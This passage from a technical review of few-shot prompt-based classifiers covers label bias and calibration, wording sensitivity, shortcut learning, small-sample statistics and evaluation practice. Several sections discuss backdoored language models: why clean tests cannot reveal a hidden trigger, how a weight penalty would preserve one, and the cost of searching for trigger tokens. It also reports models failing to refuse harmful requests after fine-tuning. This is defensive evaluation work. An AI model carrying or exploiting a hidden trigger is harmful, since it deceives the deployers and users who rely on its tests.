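- It favours labels that are common in the prompt.
- It favours labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and one negative one, in that order, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
- It favours words that were common in its pre-training text. When sorting encyclopaedia entries into 14 equally common classes, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

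Prompt-based fine-tuning does not involve ordering demonstrations unless it adds them, as LM-BFF does, but the choice and order of training examples still vary with the random seed. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, trained ALBERT on 32 examples of RTE and got an average accuracy of 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points across templates and seeds. By contrast, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) reports that six RoBERTa-large models, fine-tuned with different data orders and different starting weights for the new layer, had about the same average robustness to natural shifts.

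### Contextual calibration

The three habits mostly shift the model's answers in one direction, which suggests a simple correction. Zhao and colleagues replaced the text to be classified with "N/A", which carries no sentiment, so an unbiased model should give each label a probability of 0.5. With one two-example prompt, the model gave "Positive" 0.618 and therefore "Negative" 0.382. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability for a real input by its probability for the empty one:

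corrected score of label i = pᵢ / cᵢ

Suppose the model gives a new review a probability of 0.58 for "Positive" and 0.42 for "Negative". The corrected scores are 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10, so the answer changes to "Negative". With two classes, the correction is the same as raising the threshold for answering "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.618. The method needs no labelled data beyond the examples in the prompt.

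These are accuracies in percent with four examples in the prompt, before and after the correction. The figures after ± are standard deviations over five sets of examples.

| Task | GPT-3, 2.7 billion parameters | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 59.1 ± 10.2 → 79.9 ± 7.8 | 93.6 ± 3.3 → 94.3 ± 1.0 |
| News topics (AG News) | 43.3 ± 8.3 → 71.1 ± 8.5 | 61.0 ± 10.9 → 85.9 ± 1.3 |
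| Types of question (TREC) | 25.8 ± 11.5 → 38.6 ± 13.2 | 60.2 ± 7.6 → 69.7 ± 1.4 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 44.0 ± 1.4 → 54.5 ± 4.7 | 58.7 ± 11.9 → 60.4 ± 8.1 |

The correction helps most when the model can do the task but favours one label. It can't give the model an ability it lacks, and on RTE the smaller model still performs close to chance. The result also depends on which meaningless text is used as the empty input. On film reviews with one example in the prompt, accuracy was 66.5% without the correction and between 69.1% and 79.4% with it, depending on the text. Choosing the best text would again require labelled data, so Zhao and colleagues averaged over three such texts.

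Users can apply the same correction to a BERT-family classifier, because they can put "N/A" in the template and read the probabilities of the label words. Zhao and colleagues left open whether the correction still helps after fine-tuning.

### Wording

Large language models remain sensitive to seemingly unimportant details of the prompt. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character separating the demonstrations, using 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy differed by 18.3 to 29.4 points between the best and worst characters for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was more accurate than a smaller one but no less sensitive.

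GPT-4o had the widest range, from 33.0% with a question mark as the separator to 78.6% with an at sign. Most separators worked fairly well, so the problem is less general than this range suggests. The average was 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. The extremes matter to Su and colleagues because they are concerned that somebody could rig a ranking of models by choosing the separator. A deployer who picks an ordinary separator, such as a line break, runs a much smaller risk.

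Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. Many benchmarks compare the probabilities a model assigns to the permitted answers, such as "A" and "B", instead of scoring the answer it writes. A model can then get no credit even if it would have written a correct answer in other words. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether the full answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

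This is a good defence of chat models, but it doesn't help a classifier that uses a verbalizer. Such a classifier also decides by comparing the probabilities of a few permitted words, and the deployed system acts on that comparison, so the same error that distorts a benchmark score produces a wrong label. Fine-tuning reduces the problem for the template used in training, because it teaches the model to put the label words in the blank, but changing the template later removes some of that protection.

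Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. If two templates are each right on 90 of 100 reviews but wrong about a different ten, switching templates changes 20 answers and leaves accuracy at 90%. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured this in four models and found that on average 54% of the variability in results on single examples came from the combination of a particular wording with a particular example. On two of the tasks, the share was more than 70%. A single template was rarely the best or the worst for every example.

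Hua and colleagues found a similar result when people judged the answers to 300 questions, each asked with 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, while correctness on the other 27% depended on the template, even with the scoring problem removed.

Running the same prompt repeatedly won't reveal whether a model is sensitive to the prompt's wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes models that had to choose the 20 most important genes from a table. Some gave nearly the same list every time they received the same prompt, but a very different list when the request was slightly reworded.

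Combining several templates should help if they fail on different inputs, which fits PET's advantage over LM-BFF on AdvGLUE. Combining them also makes it easy to flag inputs on which they disagree, which a person should probably check. Sadrieh instead tried to remove the sensitivity during training. When a model trains on several wordings of the same task, each wording produces its own gradient, and for 57% of the parameters at least two wordings gave gradients with opposite signs. Keeping only the updates that agreed with the majority nearly halved the variation on single examples in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. Those experiments used large instruction datasets, so they don't show that the method works with 16 examples per class.

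### Superficial cues

A classifier can be accurate and stable while relying on a shortcut. In entailment datasets, a second sentence whose words all appear in the first usually follows from it, so a model can score well by counting shared words. HANS, a test set built to expose this shortcut, contains pairs such as "The managers near the scientist resigned" and "The scientist resigned", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first even though all its words appear there. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs in HANS, so a model that relies on it completely scores 50%.

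In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa-large on 16 to 512 examples per class. The table gives accuracy in percent on two entailment datasets, each followed by a test set that exposes the shortcut (Scramble for SNLI). The trained models in the table used 512 examples per class.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | SNLI | Scramble |
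|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template, no training | 51.1 | 62.6 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | 84.3 | 54.8 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving the weights | 82.7 | 60.2 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.4 | 52.6 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

Training made the model much better at the task but worse on the pairs designed to detect reliance on the shortcut. On one group of HANS pairs, it correctly classified nearly all of those that fit the shortcut but fewer than 10% of those that didn't. The model relied more on the shortcut as the training set grew from 16 to 512 examples per class, so a small training set is safer in this respect.

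The penalty in the third row adds a term proportional to

Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

to the training loss, where θᵢ* is the pre-trained value of weight i. It kept the model close to what it had learned in pre-training, and its benefit was greatest at around 32 examples per class. Utama and colleagues worked with a clean model. In a tampered one, the penalty would probably preserve the backdoor too, because it resists all changes to the weights and can't distinguish useful knowledge from a planted rule.

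To test whether models learn only superficially from templates, Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates for RTE. Some described the task properly, some misleadingly described a different task, such as deciding whether a text is sports news, and some inserted an irrelevant sentence about cooking stock. Models learned as fast with the irrelevant sentence as with a proper description, at every number of examples and for every model tested, including the largest GPT-3. Misleading templates had no consistent effect, though every model did worse with at least one kind. Models usually did much worse without any template text.

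The label words mattered far more than the template, and "yes" and "no" consistently worked best. This agrees with Gao and colleagues, whose score on film reviews fell nine points when they swapped "great" and "terrible". Reading a template therefore doesn't show how well it will work. The model may not use a sensible description of the task, and a strange one may do no harm if it was there during training. The same can't be assumed of hostile edits to a template, because they come after the model has adapted to the original wording.

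### Confidence

"Calibration" has several meanings in this literature, and most of them don't concern whether a confidence of 0.8 means being right 80% of the time. Zhao and colleagues say explicitly that contextual calibration has a different purpose; it moves the boundary between labels without checking confidence against correctness. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, taught 12 models to produce random numbers that follow a requested distribution, typically cutting the error by a factor of two to four. This is useful for generating varied text but doesn't show whether a classifier is less confident when it is wrong. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, uses "factual calibration" for the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular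 misconceptions.

Nookala, Liu, Utama and their colleagues all judged their few-shot classifiers by accuracy or F1, not by how well confidence matched correctness. There is reason to expect overconfidence, because training keeps pushing up the model's confidence on examples it already classifies correctly. For example, raising the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the training loss from 0.105 to 0.010. After many passes over the same 32 examples, the model may be close to certain about all of them and carry some of that certainty over to new text.

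The owner of a few-shot classifier can't easily check its calibration. Suppose the classifier gives a confidence of about 0.9 to each of 20 test reviews. If it is well calibrated, it should get about 18 right. But a classifier that is right only 80% of the time would get 18 or more right in about one such test in five. The usual corrections, which rescale the probabilities, need labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on, and someone with that many spare examples might do better to train on them.

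### What 32 examples can show

The same arithmetic limits every other measurement. If a classifier's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n examples is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For p = 0.9 and n = 32, the standard error is 5.3 percentage points. The usual rule of adding and subtracting two standard errors is unreliable with so few examples. Su and colleagues cite a warning by Bowyer and colleagues that it can mislead even on benchmarks with a few hundred questions. An exact calculation for 29 correct answers out of 32 gives a 95% interval from 75% to 98%, which is wide enough to hide the difference between most of the methods compared above.

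A classifier that passes all 32 random tests could still have a failure rate of up to 8.9%, at 95% confidence. If it fails on a share q of inputs, its chance of passing all 32 is (1 − q)³², which is 5% when q is 8.9%. At the same confidence level, ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes 299 tests without a failure, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes 2,995.

These limits hold only if the test examples are a random sample of the inputs the classifier will receive, and if nobody used them for training or for choosing the template. The limits also apply to more elaborate tests. Paramkusham tested for social bias with 100 questions, calculated a 95% interval of about ten points either way, and treated the results as only a rough indication.

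More clean tests would narrow the interval for ordinary accuracy, but they would not help with a hidden trigger. Bayes' rule makes the reason clear:

odds of a backdoor after testing = odds before × P(results | backdoor) / P(results | no backdoor)

A well-made backdoor leaves the model's behaviour on clean inputs unchanged, so results from clean tests are equally likely with or without one. They therefore don't change the odds that the model has a backdoor, whether there are 32 tests or three million. The tests do limit how often ordinary inputs can go wrong, including any that contain the trigger by accident, but they don't measure how often the model fails when an attacker adds the trigger on purpose.

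Testing possible triggers is more informative, but it can't cover all of them. Trying each of RoBERTa's about 50,000 tokens in ten reviews takes about 500,000 classifications, which is practical for a small model and should expose a rare-word backdoor that works with a single token. However, there are 2.5 billion ordered pairs of tokens, and no list could include every sentence or writing style that might act as a trigger.

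### True few-shot evaluation

Published few-shot accuracies often depend on more labelled examples than the number reported. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, use "tuned few-shot learning" for work that trains on a few examples but chooses the template, the training length or other settings using a large labelled set. In "true few-shot learning", researchers use only the few examples, both to train the model and to choose these settings.

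They tested how well two methods could choose a template under the stricter rule. Cross-validation sets aside one example, lets the model learn from the others, checks it on the one set aside, and repeats this for every example. The other method, based on minimum description length, measures how well the model predicts each example after learning from those before it. The main test used nine GPT-type models, five examples and a benchmark of simple facts with up to 16 templates for each type of fact.

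Both methods did only slightly better than picking a template at random, closing 20% to 40% of the gap between the average template and the best one. For most model sizes, the template chosen by cross-validation beat the average only about 56% of the time, and in about 27% of cases it was worse by around 13%. Neither using up to 40 examples nor using more computation consistently improved the results.

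Chance is part of the reason. Suppose one template has a true accuracy of 90%, another has 85%, and someone compares them on 32 examples. If their mistakes are independent, the worse template wins about 27% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. Trying many templates also inflates the best score. If ten templates all have a true accuracy of 85%, the best of them will score about 94% on average, so reporting that score overstates accuracy by about nine points.

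Perez and colleagues also tested ADAPET, a prompt-based method that fine-tunes ALBERT on 32 examples and so is closer to the classifiers discussed here. They left two settings open, the length of training and the share of words to mask. These are average scores over the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE:

| How the settings were chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best settings, using the large labelled set | 77.2 |
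| At random | 73.9 |
| Minimum description length | 73.4 |
| Cross-validation | 73.0 |

ADAPET's published score was 77.3, compared with 76.8 for iPET and 74.1 for PET, but without the large labelled set ADAPET scores lower than both. This shows that choices which seem minor can change a score by more than the difference between methods. It doesn't prove that the older methods are better, because Perez and colleagues doubt that those were designed without looking at labelled data either.

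Perez and colleagues recommend counting every labelled example that influenced any decision. By that rule, Gao and colleagues use 32 labels per class, 16 for training and 16 for development. Perez and colleagues also advise against borrowing settings that others tuned on the same benchmark. Nookala and colleagues took most of their settings from Gao and colleagues, so their few-shot classifiers probably perform somewhat better than a user could expect on a new task.

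### Broad trustworthiness suites

Benchmark suites that test many aspects of trustworthiness cover little of this. DecodingTrust tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE, harder variants of it, and misleading demonstrations, as well as on toxicity, privacy and fairness. TrustLLM, published in 2024, compares 16 large language models on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. Both score finished models, and neither trains a classifier on 16 examples per class, repeats the training with other examples to measure how much the results vary, or looks for a backdoor in the weights.

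A finished model's good score might still be useful if it stayed good after adaptation. Paramkusham tested this on three models with 1.1 to 2.6 billion parameters, using LoRA to adapt them to medical, legal and financial text. The training sets had 9,502 to 15,000 examples, so the study isn't few-shot, but it compares scores before and after adaptation, which the suites don't. On TruthfulQA, where scores run from 0 to 1, Gemma 2 fell from 0.53 to between 0.46 and 0.48 after medical or financial training. Llama 3.2 started at 0.43 and gained about 0.02 from legal and financial training. The same procedure can therefore help one model and harm another, and we can't tell which will happen from the original score.

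Paramkusham also counted how often the models failed to refuse 200 harmful requests. The failure rate of the two models that normally refuse rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. Mixing safety conversations into the training data was meant to prevent this, but for Gemma 2 on financial text it produced failure rates of 2%, 15% and 69.5% in three runs that differed only in the random seed.

The first version of the study reported that legal training raised Llama 3.2's failure rate from 13% to 70%. The scoring program looked for phrases such as "I can't" typed with a straight apostrophe, but the adapted model often used a curly one, so the program missed many of its refusals. After Paramkusham corrected the program, the failure rate was 8.5% before training and 10.2% after.
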